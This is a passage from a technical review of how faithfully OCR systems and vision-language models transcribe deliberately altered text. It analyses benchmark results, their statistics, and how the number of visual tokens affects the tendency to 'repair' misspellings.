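Suppose a model shown 37 × 9 = 533 reads each digit correctly 98% of the time and mistakes a 5 for a 3 in 0.5% of cases. The probability that it accidentally repairs the equation to 37 × 9 = 333 is 0.98⁵ × 0.005, or about 0.0045. The probability that it misreads at least one digit is 1 − 0.98⁶, or about 0.114. Dividing the first by the second gives about 0.04, so 100 misreadings of such equations would include about four accidental repairs, and 40 repairs would be ten times the expected number.

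The repair rate and this ratio can rank models differently. On 400 false equations, GLM-4.6V-Flash made repairs in 1.8% of its readings, 31 times the expected number. Qwen3.5-9B made them in 10.4%, but only 12 times the expected number. The rate matters more to a teacher who uses the transcriptions for marking, while the ratio is better evidence that arithmetic influenced the output. The ratios are also very uncertain (the 95% interval for GLM-4.6V-Flash runs from 8 to 160), so Kawakatsu and Ishiyama advise against ranking models by them.

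The formula assumes that a model misreads each digit independently of the others. As a check, Kawakatsu and Ishiyama counted how often a model reported the changed digit as neither the one written nor the correct one. This happened less often than the formula predicted, so the formula does not seem to underestimate ordinary misreadings.

### How much error repair can cause

Repair can raise an error rate only up to a limit. Call the original text *o*, the altered text *r* and the model's output *h*, and write *d* for edit distance. Going from the output to the altered text by way of the original can't take fewer edits than going directly, so

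d(h, r) ≤ d(h, o) + d(o, r)

A model that repairs every alteration writes what it would have written for the clean page. Then d(h, o) is its number of errors on the clean control, and the alteration adds at most d(o, r) errors.

In FaithC4's scrambled English pages, 7.3% of the words differ from the original, so a model that restores all of them adds at most 7.3 percentage points to its word error rate. Gemma4-E2B exceeded the equivalent limit in Chinese, where Lee and colleagues score individual characters. When they replaced about 5% of the characters with random ones, the model's error rate rose by 8.6 points, so at least 3.5 points of that rise must have come from something other than repair.

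A rise in WER below the limit does not prove repair. InternVL3.5-4B's WER rose by 6.9 points on the scrambled English pages, which is close to what complete repair would produce. Yet the model copied about 90% of the scrambled words correctly and restored fewer than half of the rest, so restored words made up only about 0.35% of all words. Most of the new errors were in unaltered words, where the error rate was 7.9%, compared with 1.3% on the clean pages.

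The limit depends on edit distance, not on how many letters or words have moved. In the worked line, six letters are out of place, but repair takes five edits. Swapping two neighbouring words in a six-word sentence takes two word edits, so restoring their order would give a WER of 33%. When the alteration covers a whole page, as in the strongest conditions of Karamolegkou and colleagues, the limit is usually too high to rule out much.

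### The curves four ideal readers would produce

Altering a larger share of words, and then altering them more heavily, should affect different kinds of reader differently. The table shows the CER of four idealised readers on an invented page of 100 six-letter words, counting letters only. Undoing a swap takes two edits, and undoing a shuffle is assumed to take four. The uniformly noisy reader misreads 2% of letters whatever they spell. The last reader turns nonsense into something that looks like a word, which is assumed to take one edit for a swapped word, two for a shuffled word and four for a random one.

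| Reader | Clean page | Swap in 5% of words | Swap in 25% of words | Shuffle in 25% of words | Random letters in 25% of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Repairing | 0% | 1.7% | 8.3% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Uniformly noisy | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Forces word-like strings | 0% | 0.8% | 4.2% | 8.3% | 16.7% |

The share of altered words rises up to the third column of figures, and after that only how heavily each word is altered increases. The repairing reader's error grows with both until the words become random letters. At that point, a reader that only restores original words has no original to recover, so it copies the string. A reader that turns nonsense into word-like strings doesn't need an original, and it has the most to change when the letters are random.

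Real models can combine both behaviors, in which case repair falls to zero at the greatest depth while total error stays high or keeps rising. Liang and colleagues found both in DeepSeek-OCR, which corrected "ayreadl" but also turned "qUtjpy", on a page of random letters, into "u'qtippy", which is neither a real word nor what was on the page. In Lee and colleagues' highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored 4.9% of the scrambled words and none of the random strings. But it copied only 76% of the random strings exactly, compared with 96% of the unaltered words, so a repair rate of zero doesn't prove that a model reads faithfully.

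A rising curve also doesn't identify a repairing reader, since the forcing reader's curve rises too. Scoring against the original tells the two apart, because only the forcing reader then makes errors on the swapped and shuffled words. Real noise may not be uniform, and Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that models might simply be more sensitive to unfamiliar letter sequences.

### Comparing each passage with its own control

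Some passages are harder than others even unaltered, for example because they contain rare names. To remove this difference, Karamolegkou and colleagues subtract each passage's error on the clean control from its error on the altered version, then report the median of these paired changes.

The median of the changes in each passage's error rate can differ from the change in the median error rate. Suppose three passages have error rates of 1%, 4% and 10% when clean and 9%, 5% and 12% when altered. Their error rates rise by 8, 1 and 2 points, so the median change is 2 points. But the median error rate rises from 4% to 9%, which is 5 points, even though no passage's error rate rises by that amount.

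Medians are useful because repetition collapse, in which a model emits the same tokens over and over, can inflate the mean. On scans of Arabic books, LightOnOCR-1B repeated itself on 49 lines, about 1.5% of the total. The CER on those lines averaged 6,894%, which raised the mean for all lines from 234% to 335%, while the median was 15.4%.

A median can also hide serious failures. In the Uruguayan archive studied by Gardella and colleagues, Qwen 3.6 in its reasoning mode had the lowest median CER, 1.7%, but failures on some pages raised its mean to 11.2%. Surya-OCR had the lowest mean, 8.9%, with a median of 4.0%. An archivist who can find and redo the failed pages might still prefer Qwen.

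Loops can also distort a measure of guessing. In *Hawkeye*, fine-tuning the smaller model cut its inserted words from 1.83 to 0.80 per word of reference text, mostly because fewer outputs looped. Without the looping outputs, the share of words absent from the reference was almost unchanged.

Karamolegkou and colleagues use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether an alteration raises error consistently. The test discards passages with no change and ranks the others from smallest to largest change, ignoring direction. It then adds up the ranks of the increases and decreases separately. For changes of +8, +1, +2, −3 and +5, the ranks are 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the ranks of the increases total 12 and the rank of the single decrease is 3.

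If the alteration had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be an increase or a decrease. Of the 32 possible combinations, five would give the decreases a rank total of 3 or less. The p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong, is therefore 5/32, or about 16%, well above the usual 5% threshold. Replacing the +8 with a collapse of +6,894 would leave the p-value unchanged, because the largest change would still have rank 5.

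Testing several systems increases the risk of a false alarm. With seven independent tests at the 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. The Holm correction multiplies the smallest p-value by seven, the next smallest by six, and so on. It stops at the first product above 5%, and that result and all later ones count as not significant.

A smaller rise in error can be significant on this test when a larger one is not. On the most heavily altered Arabic characters, Tesseract's error rose by a median of 5.65 points and Kraken's by 2.53, but only Kraken's rise was significant. The test depends on how consistently error rises, and Tesseract's changes presumably varied more between paragraphs. A confidence interval for the median change can also lead to a different conclusion, because the test uses the ranks of all the non-zero changes, not just the middle one. A significant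 rise shows that the alteration made transcription worse, but not whether repair was the cause.

### Pages that drop out of the comparison

Lee and colleagues exclude pages on which a model fails completely. Their program checks for signs such as nearly empty outputs, refusals, loops and text in the wrong script. For the page-level scores, it keeps only the pages that the model completed in every version, so the clean and altered results cover the same passages.

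The comparison is fair within each model but not necessarily between models. In Chinese, Gemma4-E2B's scores cover 255 of the 500 pages, while GPT-5.4-mini's cover 495. If Gemma4-E2B tended to fail on the harder pages, its scores come from an easier set of pages.

Excluding failed pages can also make the measured rise in error too small, because a page drops out if altering it sends the model into a loop. This bias is probably minor in FaithC4, because most models failed about as often on clean pages as on altered ones. But some pages are missing for other reasons. The English scores for Gemini 3 Flash, the VLM with the smallest rise in error, cover 456 of 500 pages, although Lee and colleagues list no English failures for it.

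Kawakatsu and Ishiyama keep replies that their program cannot interpret in the total and count them as not repaired. GPT-6 Luna gave an equation in the expected form for only a third of the true equations. If it failed as often on the false ones, its repair rate is low partly because it seldom gave a usable answer. Reporting the rate of uninterpretable replies beside the repair rate would show this.

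### What normalisation can hide or create

Before comparing two texts, most scoring programs normalise them by removing differences that the researchers consider irrelevant, such as markup or repeated spaces. This may hardly affect scores on ordinary text. In one *Hawkeye* test, normalisation changed the scores of 3–5% of outputs and moved no model's average by more than 0.07 points. It can matter more on altered text, because it may remove the difference that the researchers introduced.

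Dropping spaces hides a repair of "alot" to "a lot", ignoring case hides a repair of "english" to "English", and dropping accents hides a repair of "cafe" to "café".

Normalisation can also produce false repairs. Suppose a researcher removes the accent from "café" and the model faithfully copies "cafe". Once the scoring program drops all accents, the output matches both the altered word and the original. If the program checks for the original first, it counts the copy as a repair.

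Karamolegkou and colleagues drop spaces and diacritics when they score altered Greek, to measure errors in the letters alone. This lowers some systems' error rates much more than others'. On clean rendered pages, ignoring diacritics lowers Qwen3-VL-2B's median CER from 19.4% to 10.3%, but Kraken's only from 5.6% to 5.1%. Some of Qwen's accent errors may be guesses from its language prior, and the normalised score leaves them out.

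Gardella and colleagues removed formatting such as Markdown headings but kept case, accents, punctuation and hyphenation, so a corrected accent or capital letter still affected their scores. Cheng and colleagues made sure that the printed and conventional spellings of all 781 words still differed after normalisation, so that no output could match both.

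## What comparisons of many systems have found

In July 2026, Lee and colleagues published results for fifteen systems on FaithC4, their benchmark of 1,455 typeset pages in English, Chinese and Korean. Eight of the systems are general-purpose VLMs, five are VLMs trained specifically for OCR, and two (Tesseract and docTR) are traditional recognisers. The three alterations were scrambled words, random strings and look-alike letters.

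Altering the text on the English pages raised the word error rate by less than 0.8 percentage points for the traditional recognisers, 0.1 to 3.4 points for the OCR-specialised vision-language models, and up to 6.9 points for the general-purpose ones. Most of these rises were small in absolute terms. GPT-5.4-mini's, for example, averaged 1.5 points, or about nine more wrong words on a 600-word page.

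Lee and colleagues describe the result as three tiers, with traditional recognisers the most faithful and general-purpose VLMs the least. The tiers overlap, though, and Gemini 3 Flash, a general-purpose VLM, copied altered words best. It got 0.60% of the scrambled words wrong, against 0.69% for Tesseract and 0.80% for docTR, and also made the fewest errors on random strings and look-alikes.

### How many altered words the models restored

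The table gives error rates on the scrambled English pages. The last column is the product of the two before it and estimates how many of the scrambled words each system turned back into the original.

| System | Words wrong on clean pages | Unaltered words wrong on scrambled pages | Scrambled words wrong | Share of those errors that restored the original | Scrambled words restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
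| InternVL3.5-4B | 1.34% | 7.89% | 10.40% | 46% | 4.8% |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 0.42% | 3.76% | 4.81% | 59% | 2.8% |
| Gemma4-E2B | 0.84% | 4.03% | 5.54% | 35% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.40% | 2.93% | 3.95% | 31% | 1.2% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 0.68% | 2.90% | 3.92% | 30% | 1.2% |
| LightOnOCR-2-1B | 0.36% | 1.66% | 1.96% | 54% | 1.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.35% | 2.18% | 3.00% | 27% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.73% | 2.45% | 3.37% | 24% | 0.8% |
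| DeepSeek-OCR-2 | 2.04% | 4.35% | 5.95% | 14% | 0.8% |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.5 | 1.90% | 3.66% | 4.03% | 8% | 0.3% |
| MinerU2.5-Pro | 0.37% | 0.93% | 1.15% | 16% | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.70% | 2.32% | 3.49% | 2% | 0.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.35% | 0.41% | 0.60% | 0% | 0% |
| docTR | 0.57% | 0.68% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| Tesseract | 0.40% | 0.57% | 0.69% | 0% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues write that some models rewrite up to 65% of altered words. The highest figure in their own breakdown is 59%, for olmOCR-2-7B, and it is the share of the model's errors that restored the original word. Taken at face value, the published rates mean that every system restored less than 5% of the scrambled words. Ranking the systems by share of errors also gives a different order from ranking them by share of words restored. More than half of LightOnOCR-2-1B's errors were repairs, compared with about a third of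 Gemma4-E2B's, but LightOnOCR-2-1B made so few errors that it restored about half as many words as Gemma4-E2B.

Gemini 3 Flash's count of zero repairs is unlikely to be due to chance. It made about 120 errors on the roughly 20,000 scrambled words in its scored pages, a rate of 0.6%. If repairs had made up the same share of its errors as they did of Qwen3.5-4B's, there would have been more than 30.

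This result counts against the simple rule that models with stronger language priors repair more. Lee and colleagues call the models that rewrite most "the strongest-prior models", but they did not measure the priors separately. Gemini 3 Flash is almost certainly a better language model than a system with four billion parameters, so it should be better at guessing "problem" from context. But clear enough evidence from the image can outweigh even a strong prior. The comparison can't isolate what makes the difference, because Gemini differs from the open models in training, image encoder and handling of resolution.

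### Errors on words that nobody altered

The third column of the table shows that the models also got many more of the unaltered words wrong on pages with scrambled words. Qwen3-VL-4B's error rate on unaltered words was 2.93%, which is 7.3 times its rate on clean pages. Lee and colleagues conclude that a few altered words cause errors in a much larger part of the output, and that the same mechanism produces both the extra errors and the repairs. Wang and colleagues, who later trained models to copy misprints faithfully, cite this increase in errors as one of the benchmark's findings.

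One reason to doubt this is that, in all fifteen systems, the error rate on scrambled words is only 1.1 to 1.5 times the rate on unaltered words from the same pages. For Qwen3.5-4B, being on a page with scrambled words would raise an ordinary word's chance of error by 1.8 points, and scrambling the word itself would add only another 0.8. It would be odd for a misspelling to affect the words around it more than the misspelled word.

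A counting mistake could produce the same pattern. A program sorts errors into the two groups using a list of the altered words' positions on the page. Suppose the list includes word 50, but a later step splits a hyphenated word near the top of the page in two. The altered word is now word 51, and the program treats the unaltered word before it as altered. If such shifts were common, errors on altered words would end up in both groups, and the two error rates would be nearly equal.

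About 7.3% of the words on the scrambled pages differ from the original. If all of Qwen3-VL-4B's additional errors fell on those words, it would have got about 36% of them wrong. The same calculation gives 25% for the pages with random strings, where about 4% of words were altered. Lee and colleagues also asked the model to read a single highlighted word, which allows a rough check on these estimates. The model got 31% of the scrambled words and 24% of the random strings wrong, far closer to the estimates than to the published rates of 3.95% and 1.77%.

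Tesseract's results raise the same suspicion. On pages with look-alike letters, its error rate on unaltered words rose 2.7-fold, from 0.40% to 1.09%. Its network uses neighbouring letters on the same line, but it has no decoder through which altered letters in one part of a page could affect how it reads another.

Other evidence suggests the opposite. Reading a highlighted word seems to be harder than transcribing a page, because Qwen3-VL-4B got 3.6% of the unaltered words wrong in that test and only 0.4% on clean pages. If all of InternVL3.5-4B's additional errors fell on scrambled words, it would have misread more than 90% of them, which seems too many even for a weak reader. A VLM's decoder also conditions each word on the ones already written, so an odd string could plausibly cause errors in the words that follow. The published rates cannot settle the matter, but Lee and colleagues have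 released their pages and code, so someone could check whether each position counted as altered holds an altered word.

Wrong positions would also affect the estimates of repair. The share of errors that restored the original could still be about right, because the program counts a repair only where the output matches the original text and differs from the altered text. But the error rates on scrambled words would be much too low. Qwen3.5-4B would have restored about 7% of the scrambled words instead of 0.8%, and InternVL3.5-4B more than 40% instead of 5%. Gemini 3 Flash, Tesseract and docTR would still have restored almost none.

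### Larger models are not consistently more faithful

Lee and colleagues also tested several sizes of two model families on the English pages. The table gives the average rise in WER, in percentage points, over the three alterations.

| Family | 0.8B | 2B | 4B | 8B or 9B | 27B or 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Qwen3-VL | not tested | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

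According to the paper's text, the loss was lowest at two billion parameters, peaked at four billion and then levelled off. This fits Qwen3-VL, but in Qwen3.5 the smallest model lost the most, and the 4B and 9B models were practically level. In both families, the 2B model lost the least, even though it read clean pages worse than any larger model in its family.

Lee and colleagues suggest that a larger model has both a stronger language prior and better vision, and that these have opposite effects. That could explain a curve of almost any shape, and they did not test the two influences separately. The differences are also small, at most about one word in a hundred, and they report no margins of error for them. The results on model size seem to come from a separate run, since Qwen3-VL-4B's WER rises by 1.69 points on random strings in those results and by 1.33 in the main ones.

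An earlier paper by Lee and colleagues compared models much further apart in size. They altered 1,706 English documents and scored the output with a word-level F1 score. On scientific papers with scrambled words, Qwen3-VL-4B lost 11.4 points and the 235B version lost 6.5. With random strings the losses were 9.9 and 1.9 points, and with look-alikes 14.2 and 12.4. The larger model made fewer errors, but a larger share of them were repairs. It restored the original in 69% of its errors on scrambled words, against 54% for the smaller model, and in 80% against 64% on look-alikes. The larger model thus seems to have reduced ordinary misreadings more than repairs.

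OCR-specialised training had a similar effect in that paper. GLM-OCR lost at most 1.6 points on the scientific papers, but when it got a look-alike word wrong, it restored the original word two times out of three. Lee and colleagues conclude that all the VLMs tend to repair text and that specialised training mainly makes this rarer. Some of the apparent repairs of look-alikes may be misreadings, as they presumably were for Tesseract.

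They also argue that repair explains why word-level scores fell much further than character-level ones. On look-alikes, Qwen3-VL-235B lost 12.4 points of F1 but only 3.1 points of character similarity. But any small misreading would have the same effect, since one wrong letter makes the whole word wrong.

### Differences between languages

On English pages, scrambled words and look-alikes raised WER more than random strings did in fourteen of the fifteen systems. This ordering would result if systems restored altered words to their originals, because a random string has no recognisable original. But part of the difference between scrambled words and random strings comes from the test design. An English page has up to 46 scrambled words but only about 25 random strings, so a system that found both equally difficult would make almost twice as many errors on the scrambled pages.

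In Chinese, random and look-alike replacements hurt performance about equally. The two results differed by less than half a point in nine of fourteen systems, and seven systems did worse with random replacements while the other seven did worse with look-alikes. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the choice of replacements, which were all real and mostly familiar characters. A wrong Chinese character is still correctly formed, so the mistake shows only in context, whereas an English string such as "rgwuxoe" breaks the language's spelling patterns.

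Altering the text raised WER by more percentage points in Korean than in English. The average rise was 4.2 points in Korean and 1.5 in English for GPT-5.4-mini, and 1.6 and 0.1 for Gemini 3 Flash. But the models also read unaltered Korean much less accurately, so the comparison can reverse when the rise is measured as a ratio. GPT-5.4-mini's WER grew by about half in Korean, from 8.2%, and to almost five times its starting value of 0.4% in English.

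Lee and colleagues say that the three tiers hold in all three languages. But Tesseract is the only traditional recogniser they tested outside English, and it gets 40% of the words wrong on clean Korean pages. With an error rate that high, a small additional loss on altered text is weak evidence about whether traditional OCR is more faithful in Korean.

### A check on real product codes

Lee and colleagues tested whether the benchmark predicts errors on real documents by comparing it with their product-code test on 150 PDFs. Product codes resemble the random strings in FaithC4 because knowing the language doesn't help a system guess them. Among the twelve systems evaluated on both tests, those whose WER rose most on random strings tended to find fewer codes correctly. The rank correlation was −0.76, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites.

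Some individual results fit this pattern well. InternVL3.5-4B had the largest rise on random strings and an F1 score of only 47%. Qwen3.5-4B scored 94% when it worked directly from the images, slightly above the median for the pipelines that ran OCR first. The clearest exception was Qwen3-VL-4B, which had a middling rise on random strings but the lowest F1 score, 35%.

The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks because the systems didn't all extract the codes in the same way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked out the codes for seven of the twelve systems, while the other five did this themselves. Those seven were all traditional or OCR-specialised systems, and most of them did well on the benchmark anyway, so the stronger extraction model could account for some of the correlation. A small model working alone might also read a code perfectly but fail to list it.

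The twelve systems did not include the three commercial VLMs from the main comparison (Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4-mini). The gap between pipelines and direct reading therefore applies to small open models. The general-purpose VLM that copied altered words best might have closed it. Because a random code has no familiar original, the test measures how well systems copy unpredictable strings and cannot detect repair.

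### Ancient Greek and Arabic

Karamolegkou and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on much more difficult writing and altered the text far more heavily. They tested five open VLMs: three that specialise in OCR (LightOnOCR-1B, DeepSeek-OCR and olmOCR-2-7B) and two sizes of the general-purpose Qwen3-VL (2B and 8B). They compared these with Tesseract and with versions of Kraken trained on the kinds of books in the test.

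The first two columns of figures in the table are median CERs on scans of real books. The other four give the median rise in CER, in percentage points, from clean typeset text to its most disrupted version. In that version, all the words in each sentence are shuffled for the word-order test, and letters are redistributed among the words of a sentence for the character test.

| System | Scans, Greek | Scans, Arabic | Word order, Greek | Word order, Arabic | Characters, Greek | Characters, Arabic |
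|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraken | 4.1% | 3.1% | +0.05 | 0.00 | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| Tesseract | 7.5% | 24.6% | −0.01 | −0.38 | +6.1 | +5.7 |
| LightOnOCR-1B | 4.1% | 15.4% | +0.20 | 0.00 | +12.6 | +14.3 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | 6.7% | 20.8% | +0.17 | +1.65 | +12.6 | +23.6 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | 6.4% | 10.5% | +0.62 | +0.79 | +17.1 | +11.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 5.1% | 11.3% | +0.44 | +1.24 | +16.9 | +10.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 8.0% | 17.6% | +0.35 | +1.02 | +42.5 | +26.2 |

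When the letters no longer formed words, error rose more for every VLM than for either traditional recogniser, in both languages. The smallest rise among the VLMs was about twice the largest among the recognisers. Arabic Tesseract was the least accurate system on real Arabic scans, but its error on the altered text rose only about half as much as the best VLM's.

These rises are much larger than those in FaithC4, as one would expect when the alteration affects every word instead of about one in fifteen. But the rises cannot come from models restoring the original text, because nobody could work out which words the redistributed letters came from. The models must have replaced the strings with something more word-like or misread unfamiliar combinations of letters.

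Their milder Greek conditions reveal more about repair, because the original words are still recognisable in many of them. As they disrupted the characters more, the VLMs' errors rose much faster than the recognisers' did, but only comparing each output with the original text could show whether those errors came from repair or from a general difficulty with unfamiliar spelling.

Shuffling the words raised no system's CER by more than 1.65 points, whereas putting a fully shuffled sentence back in order would have raised it by tens of points. The increase was statistically significant for three of the five VLMs in Greek and one in Arabic. These models therefore copy a nonsensical sequence of familiar words almost as well as a normal sentence. Learned spelling patterns seem to influence their output much more than learned sentence patterns, at least when the page is clean. Liang and colleagues,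 who mainly studied DeepSeek-OCR, found a similar contrast between VLMs and traditional pipelines in English.

The Greek and Arabic results differ from FaithC4 on some points. Among the Qwen3-VL models, the 2B version was the most faithful in English but by far the least faithful in Greek and Arabic. It may have had too little training on these scripts, since its median CER on clean typeset Greek was about 10% ignoring accents, compared with under 7% for the 8B version. OCR-specialised training doesn't give a consistent advantage. LightOnOCR-1B and DeepSeek-OCR lost the least of the VLMs in Greek, but in Arabic the general-purpose Qwen3-VL-8B did slightly better than all three specialists.

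The clean gap between the two families may also depend on the choice of VLMs. Karamolegkou and colleagues tested only open models with up to eight billion parameters. If Lee and colleagues had done the same, they would not have found a VLM that copies scrambled words as well as Tesseract.

### What real scans add

The families could not be told apart by their overall accuracy on the scans. Kraken and LightOnOCR-1B tied in Greek, while Tesseract did worse than most of the VLMs in Greek and all of them in Arabic. Karamolegkou and colleagues attribute the gap between Kraken and Tesseract to training data. Kraken was trained on books like those in the test, whereas Tesseract was trained mainly on synthetic or modern print.

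Despite the tie in Greek, Kraken transcribed 53% of the lines perfectly and LightOnOCR-1B only 27%, so Kraken's errors were concentrated in fewer lines. An editor can correct a page with a few bad lines faster than one with a small mistake in most lines. But Tesseract got only 21% of the Greek lines right, and in Arabic it had the fewest perfect lines of any system. Familiarity with the books therefore explains the difference in perfect lines better than the type of system does.

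Only VLMs repeated words over and over, added formatting codes, or wrote Latin letters in the middle of Arabic lines. Each failure was fairly rare, with formatting codes on 6.7% of LightOnOCR-1B's Greek pages and repetition in at most 1.5% of any model's Arabic lines. These failures occur because a VLM's decoder can write anything at any length, so they distinguish VLMs from the other systems but don't show that a model guessed a particular word.

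Whether a misread word turns into another real word is more relevant to guessing. Among Arabic misreadings that changed a word's letters, 45% of the VLMs' errors were real words, compared with 34% of Tesseract's and 22% of Kraken's. Because an accurate system might misread only the hardest words, which could affect this share, Karamolegkou and colleagues repeated the comparison on 946 words that every system had misread. The systems ranked in the same order. In Greek, the figures were 27% for the VLMs together, 21% for Tesseract and 17% for Kraken, but LightOnOCR-1B's share was 16%, slightly below both recognisers.

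The VLMs also made more mistakes with accents and vowel marks. In Greek, accents and similar marks accounted for 37–57% of the VLMs' errors and 16–17% of the recognisers'. That works out to 56–224 such errors per 1,000 words for the VLMs, 42 for Tesseract and 18 for Kraken. In Arabic, the VLMs made roughly 50–100 errors in short-vowel marks per 1,000 words, and each recogniser made about 18. Karamolegkou and colleagues say that the VLMs add or remove vowel marks that the print does not determine, which would be a form of guessing. But a model that shrinks a page loses small marks first, so weak vision could explain part of the difference, especially in Greek, where the models read whole pages.

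Kraken and the VLMs also differ less in how they handle Arabic dots, which distinguish letters that otherwise share a shape, when errors are counted per word. Kraken misread dots in about 23 of every 1,000 words, and the VLMs did so in about 13 to 22. Misread dots made up 11% of Kraken's errors but only 2–3% of the VLMs', which Karamolegkou and colleagues treat as characteristic of the recogniser, which fails below the level of the word. However, Kraken's share is higher mostly because it made far fewer errors overall.

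The Uruguayan archive contains a few naturally occurring misspellings. The VLMs corrected them inconsistently, whereas docTR appeared to copy the original spelling in the four cases that Gardella and colleagues examined. But docTR also misread letters, so the researchers warn that an absence of corrections does not prove fidelity. Where the print was ambiguous, a VLM often produced an English word instead of a Spanish one. A recogniser's mistake would more likely have been garbled text, which an archivist could notice without going back to the page.

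### When only one letter is wrong

A newer test, CHAOS-Bench, suggests that VLMs miscopy many altered words, whereas the results described so far might suggest that they copy most of them correctly. *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), a technical report on a small OCR model, introduced the test, which consists of 500 pages from academic papers. According to *MonkeyOCRv2* (2026), each page has two or three words with one changed character, such as "medel" for "model". The score is the share of these words that appear in the output exactly as printed.

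HunyuanOCR-1.5 did best in its developers' comparison but preserved only 14% of the altered words. MonkeyOCRv2 later scored 3.7% higher than HunyuanOCR-1.5 and 11.9% higher than PaddleOCR-VL-1.6. If those figures are percentage points, MonkeyOCRv2 preserved about 18% of the words and PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 about 6%. Before training two general-purpose models, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-2B preserved 4% and Qwen3-VL-2B 2%.

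By contrast, most systems copied more than 95% of the scrambled words, according to FaithC4's published rates. Miscounted positions could account for only part of this gap, because even if Qwen3.5-4B got 26% of the scrambled words wrong, it would still have copied 74%.

A one-letter change is probably the easiest kind to overlook. Every other letter in "medel" supports "model", so the one changed letter has to override the model's prediction. A scrambled word has several letters out of place. Results on signs and other scenes are consistent with this explanation. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a letter with one of similar shape, the models gave the conventional spelling 42% of the time on average and copied the printed one 53% of the time. In FaithC4's highlighted-word test, Qwen3-VL-4B restored short scrambled words, which have fewer letters to move, more often than long ones.

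The type of page matters as well. On the GlitchText benchmark, which places errors in familiar passages on a plain background, the same Qwen3.5-2B copied 76% of the altered items and restored 15%. Academic pages have more complicated layouts and often smaller print, so the model may have weaker evidence for each letter. CHAOS-Bench also reports only which altered words appeared in the output. A model might have restored the missing ones, misread them or skipped the line.

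Models can score low even when the altered letters are legible. After Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B to copy altered text, it preserved up to 60% of the words on CHAOS-Bench. On their own pages, which had similar one-letter changes, a separate training run that rewarded only accurate output raised the share from 7% to 98%. Those images must have contained enough detail to identify the letters, although the training could have made the encoder keep more of that detail as well as making the decoder rely on it.

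Newer commercial models have been compared only in narrower tests. GPT-5.5 gave the conventional spelling for 19% of the misspelled scene words in Cheng and colleagues' test, so a strong recent model can still correct a single wrong letter fairly often. Gemini Flash 3.5 made only four confirmed changes in about 70,000 words of the DAISY Consortium's inquiry report, but an official report contains few misprints to correct. Neither test used FaithC4's pages, so they do not show whether other models now match Gemini 3 Flash on scrambled words, or how Gemini 3 Flash would do when only one letter is wrong.

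## How the number of visual tokens changes the result

A VLM that copies an altered page well with many visual tokens may copy it badly with only a few. The number matters most in optical compression, which renders a long text as an image so that a model can process it in fewer tokens. The compression ratio is the number of text tokens divided by the number of visual tokens that replace them.

In *DeepSeek-OCR*, Wei, Sun and Li (2025) built a model to find out how high this ratio can go. The computation a language model needs grows with the square of the length of its input, so they suggested storing the older parts of a long conversation as images and shrinking the images as they age. Their encoder divides a page into patches of 16 by 16 pixels and then reduces the number of patches sixteenfold. A 512 × 512 image yields 64 visual tokens (Tiny mode), a 640 × 640 image 100 (Small) and a 1024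 × 1024 image 256 (Base). Tiny mode therefore compresses a page of 1,000 text tokens about 16-fold, and Base mode about fourfold.

On 100 English pages from the Fox benchmark, the model reached about 97% precision at ratios below ten and about 60% near twenty. The 60% figure comes from only four pages. Wei and colleagues wrote that OCR alone could not validate the idea.

The scores would be much less relevant to storing conversations if the decoder had guessed many of the words from context. It could restore a common phrase that way, but not a telephone number or an unusual name. Relying on predictable language isn't a flaw in itself, since file compression programs such as zip do it too, but zip stores unusual text in a larger file and still returns it exactly. Each of these DeepSeek-OCR modes uses a fixed number of visual tokens whatever the page contains, so unusual text can only make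 it less accurate.

### Absurd words and random letters in three modes

Liang and colleagues typeset 112 Fox pages and several altered versions of them, then ran DeepSeek-OCR in each mode. The table gives the model's average precision.

| Mode | Visual tokens | Clean text | Absurd words | Letters swapped in 10% of words | 10% of words shuffled | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 64 | 88.0% | 76.8% | 78.1% | 76.7% | 19.8% |
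| Small | 100 | 95.2% | 91.6% | 88.1% | 86.6% | 42.1% |
| Base | 256 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 93.8% | 94.0% | 61.7% |

Absurd words lowered precision by 11.2 points in Tiny mode, 3.7 in Small and 0.6 in Base. In Base mode, which uses 256 visual tokens, the model therefore hardly depended on sentences making sense. But random strings lowered precision by 36 points in that mode, so the model did depend on familiar spelling.

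For the absurd words "breadboxed" and "Squeaker", the model wrote "rebroadcast" and "Square" instead of restoring "published" and "Speaker".

The drop in precision gives a rough estimate of how many words with swapped letters the model failed to reproduce. Precision here seems to count whole words. If so, a model that got every altered word wrong and read the rest as before would lose 9 to 10 points when 10% of the words are altered. Precision fell by 9.9 points in Tiny mode, 7.2 in Small and 4.2 in Base, so the model probably missed nearly all the altered words in Tiny mode, about three quarters in Small and somewhat over 40% in Base. The results with 5% of words altered give similar proportions. These estimates include misreadings as well as repairs, because Liang and colleagues scored the output only against the altered text.

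### How much of the accuracy is guessed

Liang and colleagues conclude that most of the model's accuracy in its compressed modes comes from "linguistic hallucination, not visual recognition". They base this mainly on the fall in word accuracy from 88% to 20% in Tiny mode. But the model may have read more than 20% of the letters correctly. In one of their examples, it read "pWxZCks" as "piwZckus", which counts as a wrong word even though it keeps six of the seven letters in order (ignoring case).

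If the model reads each letter independently and the random strings are evenly spread in length from two to ten letters, a word precision of 19.8% corresponds to reading about 72% of the letters correctly. For Small and Base, the figures would be about 85% and 92%. These estimates are rough because real errors aren't independent, but they suggest that even 64 visual tokens carry a good deal of information about the letters.

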